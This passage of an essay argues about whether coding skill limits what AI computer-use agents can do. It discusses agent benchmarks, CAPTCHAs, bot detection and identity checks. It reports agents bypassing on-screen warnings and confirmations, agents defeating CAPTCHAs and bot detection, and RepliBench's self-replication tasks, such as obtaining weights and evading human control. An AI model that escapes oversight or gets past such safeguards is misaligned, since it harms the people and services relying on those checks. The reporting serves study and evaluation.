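Ryle (1945) answered a reply of the same form in an earlier lecture, *Knowing How and Knowing That*. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent can recite them all on demand but still plays badly. Someone who thinks that intelligence consists of knowing truths could say that the opponent did not "really" know them. Ryle replied that the opponent might remember the right maxim at the right moment and still not see how to apply it. Teaching the opponent another maxim about how to apply the first would raise the same problem. An agent with a perfect library of programs would be in a similar position, since it would still have to know which one to run and when.

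Some philosophers reject Ryle's distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true. *Ryle On Rules And Creativity* (2010), an essay that defends Ryle, reports that Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Snowdon also questions the distinction in *Knowing How and Knowing That*. The point about coding does not depend on who is right. Even if knowing how to persuade a seller consists entirely of knowing facts, most of those facts are about people and prices, not programs.

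The wider definition of coding skill makes the ceiling claim true by definition. If coding skill includes working out what to write for any task, then an agent that loses a negotiation lacks coding skill, because it failed to find the one-line program that would have won. An agent that types the wrong diagnosis into a medical form or saves a dull poem to a file lacks coding skill for the same reason. Every failure on a computer becomes a failure of coding, and every success becomes evidence of coding skill. The ceiling claim would then mean only that an agent can do no more on a computer than it is able to do on a computer, and no test result could count against it.

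The wider definition also means that a programming test no longer measures coding skill. Evaluators could tell from a score of 10% on SWE-Bench that a model was bad at repairing software faults, but not whether it could win a negotiation, make a diagnosis or write a good poem. To measure coding skill in the wide sense, they would need to test everything people do on computers, which they hope to avoid by using programming tests.

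The two meanings are especially easy to confuse when someone defends the claim with one and applies it with the other. For example, an agent might score 10% on a programming test but be very persuasive and have a ready-made tool for sending email. A defender using the wide meaning can say that the agent's success at persuading people shows its real coding skill, so it does not contradict the ceiling claim. An evaluator who then takes the 10% score as a measure of that skill would wrongly conclude that the agent could do little on a computer.

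A defender could also choose an intermediate definition, in which coding skill includes finding out what a client wants from a piece of software but not persuading sellers or guessing rivals' bids. Evaluators could test this skill by giving an agent a vague request and a client to question, so the ceiling claim would again be a factual claim that could be wrong. The claim would still fail for buying the van, because a computer-use agent could do that without making software or questioning a client.

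## The objection from interfaces built for human eyes and hands

Much software has no API that an agent can reach. To use it, an agent has to find the right menu, click in the right place and notice when the screen changes, and none of this is programming. An agent could therefore write excellent programs and still fail at ordinary office work.

This objection mainly counts against the premise that coding skill is enough for any digital task. An agent that codes well but cannot use a graphical interface does less than its coding skill allows, which is consistent with the claim that coding skill sets a ceiling on what an agent can do. That claim fails only if an agent can do more through a graphical interface than with programs it writes itself.

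### How an agent operates a screen

Suppose a computer-use agent is booking a trip and an advertisement pops up over the page. To close it, the agent goes through five steps, each of which can go wrong:

1. It receives a screenshot. This is a still picture, so the agent misses whatever happens between one screenshot and the next.
2. It locates the element it needs, here the button that closes the advertisement. Other controls may be out of sight in a menu, a tab or a dialog box.
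3. It chooses coordinates for the click. If they are slightly off, the click may land on the advertisement and open another page.
4. A program performs the click. If the screen has changed since the screenshot, the coordinates may be out of date.
5. It takes a new screenshot and checks the result. If it skips this check or misreads the picture, it carries on as if the advertisement had gone.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer-use agents on long tasks, includes a travel site with a pop-up that keeps moving. A person can close such a pop-up easily. Agents found the close button in the screenshot, but it had moved by the time they clicked.

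Several models in this test wrote their clicks as short pieces of Python, but programming skill does not help an agent read the right coordinates off a picture.

Longer tasks bring further difficulties. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 failed attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to use desktop applications through the screen. In 39% of them, the agent mainly failed to find its way to the right control. In the other 61%, it mainly made mistakes in the procedure, such as doing steps in the wrong order, missing a confirmation or stopping too early.

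The researchers then rewrote the instructions for 176 tasks to list the menus to open and the buttons to press. The agent finished a fifth faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%. Detailed instructions were evidently not enough, since the agent still had to recognise each control and keep track of where it was.

### METR's comparison of 2025

In July 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which compares AI progress in different fields. The paper measures a system's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks at which the system succeeds half the time.

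METR ran no new experiments for most of this work. It took nine existing tests and estimated how long their tasks take people, then fitted a curve to the published scores of AI systems. Leaving aside an allowance for lucky guesses, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the system's time horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when *t* equals *h*. With β at 0.6, a system with a one-hour horizon has a 65% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 35% chance of completing a two-hour one.

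Time horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes for software, mathematics contests and science questions. For computer use, the horizon of the best systems in March 2025 was about 50 times shorter, or about two minutes if the software horizon was 100 minutes. The computer-use horizon was growing at a similar rate but was about two years behind.

One suggested cause was inaccurate clicking. OSWorld, the easier predecessor of OSWorld 2.0, reported misplaced clicks in more than three-quarters of the 550 failures it examined. The agents often planned the right steps and then missed the button. METR doubted that this was the whole explanation, because agents also did badly on WebArena, a test in which they could read a web page's structure as text.

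The factor of 50 is a rough estimate, and the same article also gives a range of 40 to 100. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it could not measure β and assumed the value of 0.6 that it had found for software tasks. It described its uncertainty about OSWorld as high. Even so, a gap this large shows that in early 2025 a system's coding ability was a poor guide to what it could do with a mouse.

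### Scores in 2026

The gap on short tasks has mostly closed. In 2025 the best systems completed a little over 40% of OSWorld's tasks, according to the research group Epoch AI, while people completed about 73%, with a median time of under two minutes. By August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, lists that score under models that worked without writing code. The best system of any kind scored 90.2%. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the software-repair test, according to R&D World (2026).

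Clicking is also much less of a problem than it was. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can point to the right element in a crowded, high-resolution screenshot of professional software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 92.7%, against 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Long tasks remain harder. The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must claim travel expenses through an outdated website. It has to find the amounts in receipts and bank records, get an employee's details from an earlier report and react to an email that arrives halfway through.

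When the test came out in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. Its partial score, which gives credit for each requirement met, was 54.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached a partial score of 72.6% on the tasks that need no internet connection, taking about 40 minutes per task. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% and 41.7% of tasks completed in full. Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading for that run, so its results are only roughly comparable to the June scores.

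METR's formula can convert these results into very rough time horizons. If every task took the median time and β were again 0.6, completing 20.6% of the tasks would imply a horizon of about 20 minutes, and completing 41.7% would imply a little over an hour. Both are far longer than the two-minute horizon of early 2025. Software horizons have also grown since then, so these figures do not show how large the gap between these horizons and those for software is now.

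Any single time horizon for computer use is also questionable, because tasks that are short for people can be hard for agents. Among the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. Even short tasks were difficult when they needed quick reactions or a careful look at the result.

Agents struggle with the long tasks mostly for reasons other than clicking or coding. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that they forgot requirements, overlooked messages that arrived while they worked, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes. These weaknesses would also hurt an agent that worked entirely through code, so the low scores are only partly evidence for the objection from screens.

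### Working with the page's code instead of its picture

The main reply to the objection is that a coding agent often does not need to look at the screen. A web page arrives as code, which the browser uses to build the Document Object Model (DOM), a structured description of every heading, text box and button. A script can find the box labelled "message", fill it in and press the button labelled "Send", wherever they appear on the screen. It could close the moving pop-up in the same way. On a desktop computer, a script can often edit a document or spreadsheet file without opening the application.

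Agents already do a lot of their work without the visible interface. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, although it could have used the screen throughout. Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between these methods and the screen.

Zhou and colleagues compared screen agents with command-line agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, using the same goals, starting points and checks for both. Screen agents could only click, drag, scroll and type. Command-line agents had to use a library of commands written for each application, such as one that adds a page to a diagram. The table gives the share of tasks that the best agent of each kind completed.

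| Tasks | Screen (GPT-5.4) | Commands (GPT-5.5) | Repaired commands (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 440 | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |
| Web browsing | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Audio | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Visual design | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Making games | 84.2% | 100% | 100% |

The screen agent did better overall even though GPT-5.5 is the stronger model. With commands, GPT-5.4 completed only 24.3% of the tasks, less than half of what it completed through the screen. Commands were better for some work that looks visual, such as diagrams, because a diagram is also a list of shapes, labels and connections. In one task that required a four-page diagram, command-line agents created the pages and shapes directly, while screen agents ran out of steps before finishing.

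The researchers barred the command-line agents from writing their own programs to solve tasks, so these results do not show that coding is worse than clicking. Of 80 failures they examined, 94% came from commands that were missing or did not work as described. They then had GPT-5.5 repair the library, which raised its success rate to 69.3%. This supports the defender's view that an agent can expand what it is able to do by writing code. But the repairs drew on the checks used to mark the tasks, so Zhou and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound, not as what an agent would achieve with unfamiliar software.

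*OpenComputer* (2026) gives a fairer test of coding, because its command-line agent could write its own scripts. On 343 tasks suitable for both methods, screen agents still succeeded more often. The command-line agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, was faster, averaging 141 seconds per task. Through the screen, the same model averaged 622 seconds and GPT-5.4 averaged 288.

On phones, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found the opposite. Every command-line agent beat every screen agent on 45 tasks, and the best completed 68.9%. No screen agent completed more than 11% of the tasks that involved several apps. However, the paper's selection of tasks favoured the command line, and its screen agents used smaller models than the best command-line agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

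Agents that can use both the screen and commands tend to do best. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), a model trained to combine them attempted the same 244 desktop tasks twice, once with the screen alone and once with a command line as well. It completed 41 more tasks with the command line, a gain of 17 percentage points. *HybridCUA* (2026) also concludes that the two methods complement each other, and *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes the combination as substantially more efficient than either method alone. In one example from that report, the agent processes the material with commands and then checks the result on the screen.

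### Where the screen still matters

The reply works when the agent can reach the software's code or files and these contain what the task depends on. Some software meets neither condition. A company may run a program on a remote machine and send its staff only video of the screen. An agent then has no page structure to read or file to edit, so it has to work from the video, as the staff do. *ClawGUI* (2026) presents an agent for phones and other devices that uses commands where the software permits them and the screen for everything else.

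In other cases, an agent can access the code but miss something important by working on it directly. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to add approved purchases to a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 edited the code inside the file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Claude Opus 4.7, which stayed closer to the visible interface, kept the spreadsheet's structure intact but missed one approval. Better coding might have prevented GPT-5.5's mistake, but it is less clear that it would help an agent judge an edited video or a page layout by how it looks.

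An agent that bypasses the interface can also bypass its safeguards. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of 216 attempts at OSWorld 2.0 tasks, which the researchers counted as a safety concern. Applications show warnings and confirmation requests on screen, and an agent that edits the underlying data may never see them.

In the example of the supplier's website, an agent could manage without coding skill. When software is available only as a picture, coding skill is not enough, because even a good programmer cannot use the software without being able to read the picture. The reply also assumes that a website will accept a script's actions as readily as a person's, but many websites try to detect and block programs.

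## The objection from CAPTCHAs and bot detection

A website can give visitors a CAPTCHA, an automatic test meant to let people through and stop programs. An agent that writes excellent software but cannot find the traffic lights in a photograph may be unable to open an email account. Like the objection from screens, this one counts mainly against the premise that coding skill is enough for any digital task.

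Websites test whether visitors are human because programs can repeat some actions far too often. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science, which the technology site Slashdot held in November 1999. Students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other university had fewer than 1,000.

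### A test based on an unsolved problem

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". A program generates and grades the puzzles. Anyone may read its code, and only the random numbers used to generate each puzzle are kept secret.

Nobody can prove that every program must fail a CAPTCHA because, as von Ahn and colleagues pointed out, the human brain, seen as a mechanism, is itself a program that passes. They therefore borrowed an approach from cryptography, where a code's security often depends on a mathematical problem that experts have tried and failed to solve. A CAPTCHA's security depends in the same way on an unsolved problem in AI.

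Under their definition, at least a share α of people must each have a probability above β of passing the test. If any program passes with a probability above η, that program must be usable to solve a hard AI problem. "Hard" means that no current program solves the problem and that AI researchers agree a solution is difficult to find. Whether a problem is hard therefore depends on the state of the field at the time, and the paper acknowledged that many researchers expected all such problems to be solved eventually.

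Von Ahn and colleagues called this a win-win situation. Either nobody breaks the test and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and thereby solves a useful problem in AI.

As long as people do better than programs, a website can widen the gap by setting several puzzles. A program that passes 10% of the time will pass two independent puzzles in a row only 1% of the time, while a person who passes 95% of the time will pass both about 90% of the time. The number of puzzles needed for a given reliability is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the two pass rates. If programs improved from 10% to 75%, the gap would shrink from 85 percentage points to 20, and a website might need about 18 times as many puzzles, which few visitors would tolerate.

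*Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the idea behind these tests as economic: the task should be easy for a person and expensive for software. On this view, a CAPTCHA can be useful even if some programs pass it, because somebody who wants ten thousand accounts has to pay ten thousand times. The cost may hardly matter to an agent that needs one account.

### Distorted words and photographs

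Early CAPTCHAs showed a distorted word and asked the visitor to type it. Yahoo used one to stop programs from opening thousands of free email accounts a minute. These puzzles tested the ability to read warped letters, which the text-recognition software of the time was bad at.

According to @IT's *AIエージェント時代、CAPTCHAは消えるのか？* (2026), an article from a Japanese technology news site, attackers then improved their text recognition, and websites added more distortion and noise, which made the words harder for people to read too. The article reports that machine learning then made computers much better at reading. In *HLL* (2026), Song, Su and colleagues found that four of the eight AI models they tested copied out every distorted text correctly.

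In the 2010s, many websites switched to grids of photographs in which visitors had to select every picture of, say, a bicycle or a pedestrian crossing. These puzzles tested object recognition, and computers soon improved at that too. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that an AI model could solve Google's image puzzles with 100% accuracy, according to the United Nations University article *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI*.

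General-purpose agents had more trouble with the same kind of puzzle. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* describes a test of three 2025 models on Google's image grids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. There were only 75 trials, so if each model had 25, Claude succeeded once more than Gemini. Roundtable builds systems for telling people from bots, so it has an interest in showing where puzzles fall short.

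GPT-5 did badly mainly because it was slow. It reasoned at length before each action and repeatedly selected and deselected the same squares, so the puzzle often expired before the model finished. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes similar trouble in 2026 with a much newer Claude model, which questioned its own choices until a CAPTCHA expired.

Success also depended on the kind of grid. Gemini solved 56.3% of the grids in which the pictures stayed the same, but 13.3% of those in which a new picture replaced each one it selected. Agents often took the new pictures to mean they had made a mistake, and tried to undo correct choices. No model solved more than 2% of the grids in which one object could span several squares. The agents misjudged the object's edges and nearly always selected a perfect rectangle.

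### Puzzles that require clicking, dragging and planning

Other CAPTCHAs require the visitor to change something on the page, such as by sliding a piece into a gap, rotating a picture or clicking icons in a given order. These puzzles require the same skills as other on-screen work.

In 2025 these puzzles still stopped most agents. Open CaptchaWorld, a collection of 225 puzzles of 20 types, was among the first tests that made agents solve CAPTCHAs by interacting with a web page. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, and the best agent solved 40.0%. *CaptchaMind* (2026) cites this result as evidence that CAPTCHAs were a critical bottleneck for agents. Halligan, a system built specifically to solve visual CAPTCHAs, did better in 2025, solving 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles of 26 types.

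MCA-Bench, which appeared at a conference in 2026, has 4,000 artificial test puzzles of 20 types. The model outputs its answer in a fixed format instead of working through the puzzle in a live browser, so the benchmark is better suited to measuring recognition and reasoning than to predicting whether an agent would get through a real page.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorCAPTCHA*, tried to match what a visitor would meet on the web. They had an AI agent look for CAPTCHAs on the sign-up and login pages of 10,000 popular websites, and it found them on 2,095. They sorted these into 18 types, collected 1,000 puzzles and estimated from links between websites how often a visitor would meet each type. An agent's score is its weighted pass rate:

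weighted pass rate = sum over all types of (share of encounters × share of puzzles solved)

Two types of image grid make up 71% of encounters, so they largely determine the score. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40.2%. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on CAPTCHAs scored 49.6%.

Some failures came from the browser software rather than the models. Four of the agents used software that treats each picture as a single object, so they could not click on a particular spot inside a picture or drag a piece of it, and they scored zero on all six CAPTCHA types that required this. Other agents recognised the right object but clicked beside it, or could not make sense of abstract icons. Gemini fully solved only 14.7% of one type of image grid because a single wrong square counts as a failure, although its selections averaged 70.2 out of 100 when partly correct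 answers received credit.

The general-purpose models in MirrorCAPTCHA date from 2025. Song and colleagues tested newer ones on ten types of puzzle, first on a clean page and then on a page with distracting content. For eight of the types, they also ran a version in which an agent had to give the right answer and its clicks and drags had to be consistent with really solving the puzzle. The table gives the success rates of the five strongest models.

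| Model | Clean page, ten types | Distracting page, ten types | Answer checked, eight types | Answer and process checked, eight types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |

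Claude Opus 4.6 found the right answer far more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but passed only about half as often when the test also checked how it reached the answer. In failed attempts at the ordinary puzzles, weak models misread the text or the category, mid-level ones chose the right target but clicked or dragged inaccurately, and strong ones mostly struggled to follow a set order or restore a scrambled picture over many moves.

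*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 new test puzzles of the same 20 types as Open CaptchaWorld. People solved 94.1% of them. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. A small, freely downloadable model scored 11.4%, mainly because it rarely pressed the button to submit its answer. After training on similar puzzles, it scored 71.7%.

*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agents had largely solved the older collections by November 2026. It introduces 125 harder tasks that depend on understanding three-dimensional space, such as moving a sofa round the corner of a corridor. The human testers, who were three of the researchers, solved 94.1%, taking 33 seconds on average. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9%.

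Inaccurate clicking, a common problem in the older studies, caused none of these three models' failures. In 57% of cases they had misread the picture. Three freely downloadable models, whose full reasoning the researchers could examine, rarely recovered from such mistakes. Their reasoning included doubts about the mistaken reading in 89% of failed attempts but dropped it in only 7.5%, and in 74% it described details that were not in the picture.

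More reasoning helped some models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.6% at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.4% at its highest, and GPT-6 Astra rose from 67.2% to 83.2%. In an actual CAPTCHA, extra reasoning also takes time, as GPT-5's results showed.

A website could still separate people from GPT-6 Astra by setting three of these puzzles in a row. If the results were independent, people would pass all three 83% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 41% of the time. But the website would turn away one person in six, after a test lasting more than a minute and a half.

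### Judging the visitor instead of the answer

As puzzles have become less reliable, websites have come to rely more on bot detection, which means judging from a visitor's browser, network and behaviour whether it is a program. The visitor often has nothing to solve, whereas a CAPTCHA in the original sense tests what the visitor can do. Telegraph India's *Websites no longer trust visitors* explains that some systems show a puzzle only when this background evidence looks suspicious.

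Behaviour can distinguish people from agents even when their answers do not. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) compared the two on image grids and found no statistically significant difference in their scores. The order in which they clicked and how they moved between rows and columns still reliably distinguished them.

Google's widely used reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a score from 0 to 1 without showing a puzzle, and by default a website accepts visits that score at least 0.5. Cloudflare's Turnstile mainly checks whether the browser appears genuine. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35,786 of 350,174 popular websites had at least one of four major systems on their landing pages. Of those 35,786 websites, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3 and 25% used the older version that can show image grids. These figures are low estimates,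 because many websites protect only their login or payment pages.

Bot-detection systems differ greatly in how many programs they catch. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five systems, including Roundtable's own, Proof of Human. Programs filled in forms, answered surveys and did similar tasks in 150 sessions per system. Proof of Human caught the most, at about 87%, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha's system. FingerprintJS Pro and Turnstile caught the fewest, and the lowest score was 33%. ChatGPT agent, which operates a browser for its user, got past reCAPTCHA v3 but not Proof of Human.

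Only a third of the sessions involved AI agents, and the rest involved simple scripts and browser-automation tools, so these percentages do not show how many AI agents each system caught. A system that caught every simple script and nothing else would also have scored 33%. Roundtable did not measure how often the systems mistook people for programs, so a system that rejected every visitor would have scored 100%. The company was testing its own product against competitors, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

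Roundtable attributes the differences to behaviour, because the three best systems analyse how visitors type and move as well as what device they use. University researchers Ousat and colleagues tested eight AI agents against four systems. They found instead that when reCAPTCHA showed no puzzle, its result depended mainly on the state of the browser and account that the agent presented. Turnstile was more sensitive to how the agent controlled the browser. The same model could pass or fail depending on the browser it used.

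### Coding skill and the two kinds of test

Coding skill is not enough to solve some CAPTCHAs, and most people who solve CAPTCHAs have never written a program. Claude Fable 5 solved nearly all of the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, yet its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, solved only 44.5% of the spatial puzzles in TuringSpace.

The results also count against the ceiling claim itself. Ding and colleagues trained a small model on thousands of spatial puzzles, using clicks and drags rather than programming, which raised its success rate from 1.6% to 33.1%. Kimi K3, a model about 300 times larger, scored 32.0%. The researchers did not measure coding skill, but the small model is very probably the worse programmer. If coding skill set the limit on solving these puzzles, Kimi K3 should have had a clear advantage.

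A defender of the ceiling claim could find some support in the original theory. Von Ahn and colleagues described a CAPTCHA as a test that is hard to write a program to pass, so perhaps an agent that fails has not managed to write that program. But in 2003 the best programmers in the world could not write it either, because they did not know how to make a computer recognise warped letters, which was a research problem in machine vision. The defender could count solving that problem as coding skill only by using the wide definition that makes the ceiling claim true whatever happens.

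Ability tests are becoming a weaker barrier. The best agent solved 40.0% of Open CaptchaWorld in 2025, and just over a year later researchers had to design new puzzles to find a large gap between people and the best models. Even on those, an agent with GPT-6 Astra's success rate would pass at least one of two independent puzzles 93% of the time. Designers can switch to new problems, as von Ahn and colleagues expected, but the new puzzles still have to be quick and easy for people. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) reverses the test with a time limit that AI agents can meet and people cannot.

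hCaptcha, which sells these tests, disputes that puzzles are obsolete. It says that its challenges have improved along with the models and regularly reduce the volume of attacks by 70 to 90%. It also expects small differences between people and models to remain useful for years. The figures come from the seller, but they are compatible with the benchmark results, because a puzzle that an expensive model solves three times out of four can still make mass abuse unprofitable, though it would rarely stop a single determined agent.

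Some agents stop at a CAPTCHA because they refuse to attempt it. Roundtable noticed that many agents refused, and Ding and colleagues added a sentence to their instructions authorising the models to solve the puzzles. A refusal can prevent an agent from finishing its task, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have solved the CAPTCHA.

Bot detection is a different kind of obstacle, which better vision or faster reasoning would not remove. Coding skill helps somewhat, since a programmer has more control over the software that a website checks. But a website may block a good programmer and admit a poor one because it trusts the poor one's browser and account. Tests of ability are therefore a less reliable guide to whether an agent will get through. Some companies now propose that agents carry signed identities, so that a website can check who is responsible for a visitor instead of guessing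 whether it is human.

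## The objection from account and identity checks

Before a service opens an account or moves money, it may require a code from the applicant's phone, a passport or a picture of the applicant's face. An agent with no phone, passport or face cannot make up for this by programming or solving puzzles well, so coding skill is not enough to complete a task that starts with opening a bank account. Agents have steadily improved at CAPTCHAs, but that skill does not get them through an identity check, which depends on what the applicant has.

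### Having something and being able to do something

A visitor with enough ability can solve a CAPTCHA using only what is on the page, but the random six-digit code that a bank sends to a customer's phone does not appear there. Someone without the phone can only guess, and if the bank allows three guesses, the chance of success is three in a million. As with the sealed bids for the van, the right program may be only one line long, but coding skill does not reveal which line. Because the code is random, there are also no earlier results that would help predict it.

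People also fail identity checks for reasons unrelated to skill. A gifted 12-year-old programmer cannot open a brokerage account alone, and a tourist without a local phone number may not be able to register for a city's hire bikes. An adult who struggles with computers but has a passport and a local phone number can do both.

Abilities also spread more easily than possessions. If a developer trains a model to recognise traffic lights, every copy of the model can recognise them, but a thousand copies of an agent working for one person still have only that person's passport to use. Services check identity partly because a limit of one account per passport holds however many programs a person runs.

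The distinction is less sharp in practice, because applicants usually send a service evidence that they have something, such as a photograph of a passport, rather than the thing itself. The easier it is to produce that evidence without the passport, the more the check becomes a test of skill.

### What each check ties an account to

The common checks differ in how closely they connect an account to a particular human being.

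| Check | What the applicant needs | What the account then leads back to |
|---|---|---|
| Email confirmation | An inbox | Another account, often one that asks for little proof |
| Code by text message | A phone line | A phone company's customer |
| Payment card | A working card | A bank's customer |
| Passkey or security key | A particular device | Whoever holds the device |
| Identity document | A passport or driving licence | A person in a government's records |
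| Selfie or video | A face that matches the document | The body of that person |
| Company registration | A registered company | A legal entity and the people who run it |

Many of these checks rely on an earlier check by someone else. A shop that accepts a card trusts the bank to know its customer, and a website that texts a code relies on the phone company, which in many countries must register SIM card buyers. The stronger chains of checks eventually lead back to a human being.

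Banks have some of the strictest checks, because laws against money laundering require them to know who their customers are. Forming a company does not remove the need for a human, since the bank normally also has to identify the people who own or control the company. An AI agent cannot itself be the customer, so a person or company has to be.

### How agents did on a simulated identity check

*RepliBench*, a test the UK government's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, includes an identity check. It concerns replication, in which an AI system copies itself across the internet without human help. The researchers identified four things an agent would have to do: get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), set up working copies on other computers, obtain money or computing power, and keep the copies running without people regaining control. They divided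 these into 86 tasks in 20 families. The agents worked in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

The best of the five models in the *RepliBench* paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when only the hardest versions counted. The score is a generous one, because it measures the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a model has a chance *p* of completing a task on each independent attempt, the score is:

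score = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A model therefore needs only a 6.7% chance on each attempt to score 50%.

The agents were good at navigating the websites of cloud computing providers and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the identity check, which required the agent to supply a selfie and a matching identity document for an invented person.

This result supports the objection less strongly than it seems to, because the task measured a skill that can improve. The simulated check was simple and the models' pictures were poor, so the institute expected substantially higher scores with newer image generators. A real bank may also consult official records, which contain no entry for an invented person however good the pictures are. Another task, signing up for Amazon's cloud service, included confirmation by email and text message. Because this confirmation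 was simulated, success showed that an agent could follow the steps but did not test whether it could get its own phone line.

Some scores may also be lower because models sometimes refused to continue after they detected that they were in a simulation, or skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious.

These models are now far out of date. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracked progress on 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute mentioned identity checks as an example of the tasks but gave no separate score for them. It warned that the tasks were simplified, so success did not guarantee the same result in a real setting. In late November 2026 the institute listed no second edition among its publications.

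Some routes to the same end involve no identity check. Mint's *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate* describes later research by Anthropic, in which stronger models completed the whole replication process in simplified tests without renting a computer.

### Who answers for this visitor?

Operators who try to keep programs off their websites usually assume that a program means abuse. But a shop that blocks every program now also turns away customers who have sent an agent to buy shoes. The shop mainly needs to know who will pay and whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong.

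In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to prove that a real person stands behind an account without revealing which person. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that each applicant is a real person and gives each person at most one credential. The holder's device can then use cryptography to prove to a website that it has a valid credential without showing whose it is. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so websites cannot combine their records of the same person, even with the issuer's help.

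The proposal relied on AI systems at the time being unable to pass for people offline or break modern cryptography. It does not prevent a person from lending a credential to an agent, and Adler and colleagues saw vouching for an agent as a possible use. But someone with a thousand agents would still have only one credential to lend.

Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, lets websites identify an agent's operator. The operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs its requests with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public one. Any program can send a header with a false browser name, but only a program with the secret key can produce a matching signature. The signature also covers the website's address and an expiry time, which limits the harm if someone copies the signature.

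A valid signature identifies the operator that sent the agent, but not the customer the agent is working for. *aCAPTCHA* mentions a commerce protocol, built on Web Bot Auth, that lets shops recognise registered agents and link them to particular consumers.

Delegated logins make a similar link for a single account. The user logs in to the service and approves a list of permissions, such as reading a calendar but not changing it. The service then issues a token, a string of characters that the agent sends with its requests instead of the user's password. The token lets the service distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, and the user can cancel it without changing the password.

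Knowing who operates an agent leaves some doubt about what the agent is. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) point out that whoever controls the computer an agent runs on can tamper with its model, inputs or outputs. They propose an "Agent Identity Document" that describes the agent's setup and how others can verify its outputs.

*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) instead proposes a test to show that a visitor is an AI agent. A program creates a small imaginary situation, turns it into a written report and computes the answer to a question about it. The visitor receives only the report and the question. A language model should be able to answer correctly, but a simple script should not. This is again a test of ability, so passing it does not show who is responsible for the agent.

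### The reply that an agent can use a person's identity

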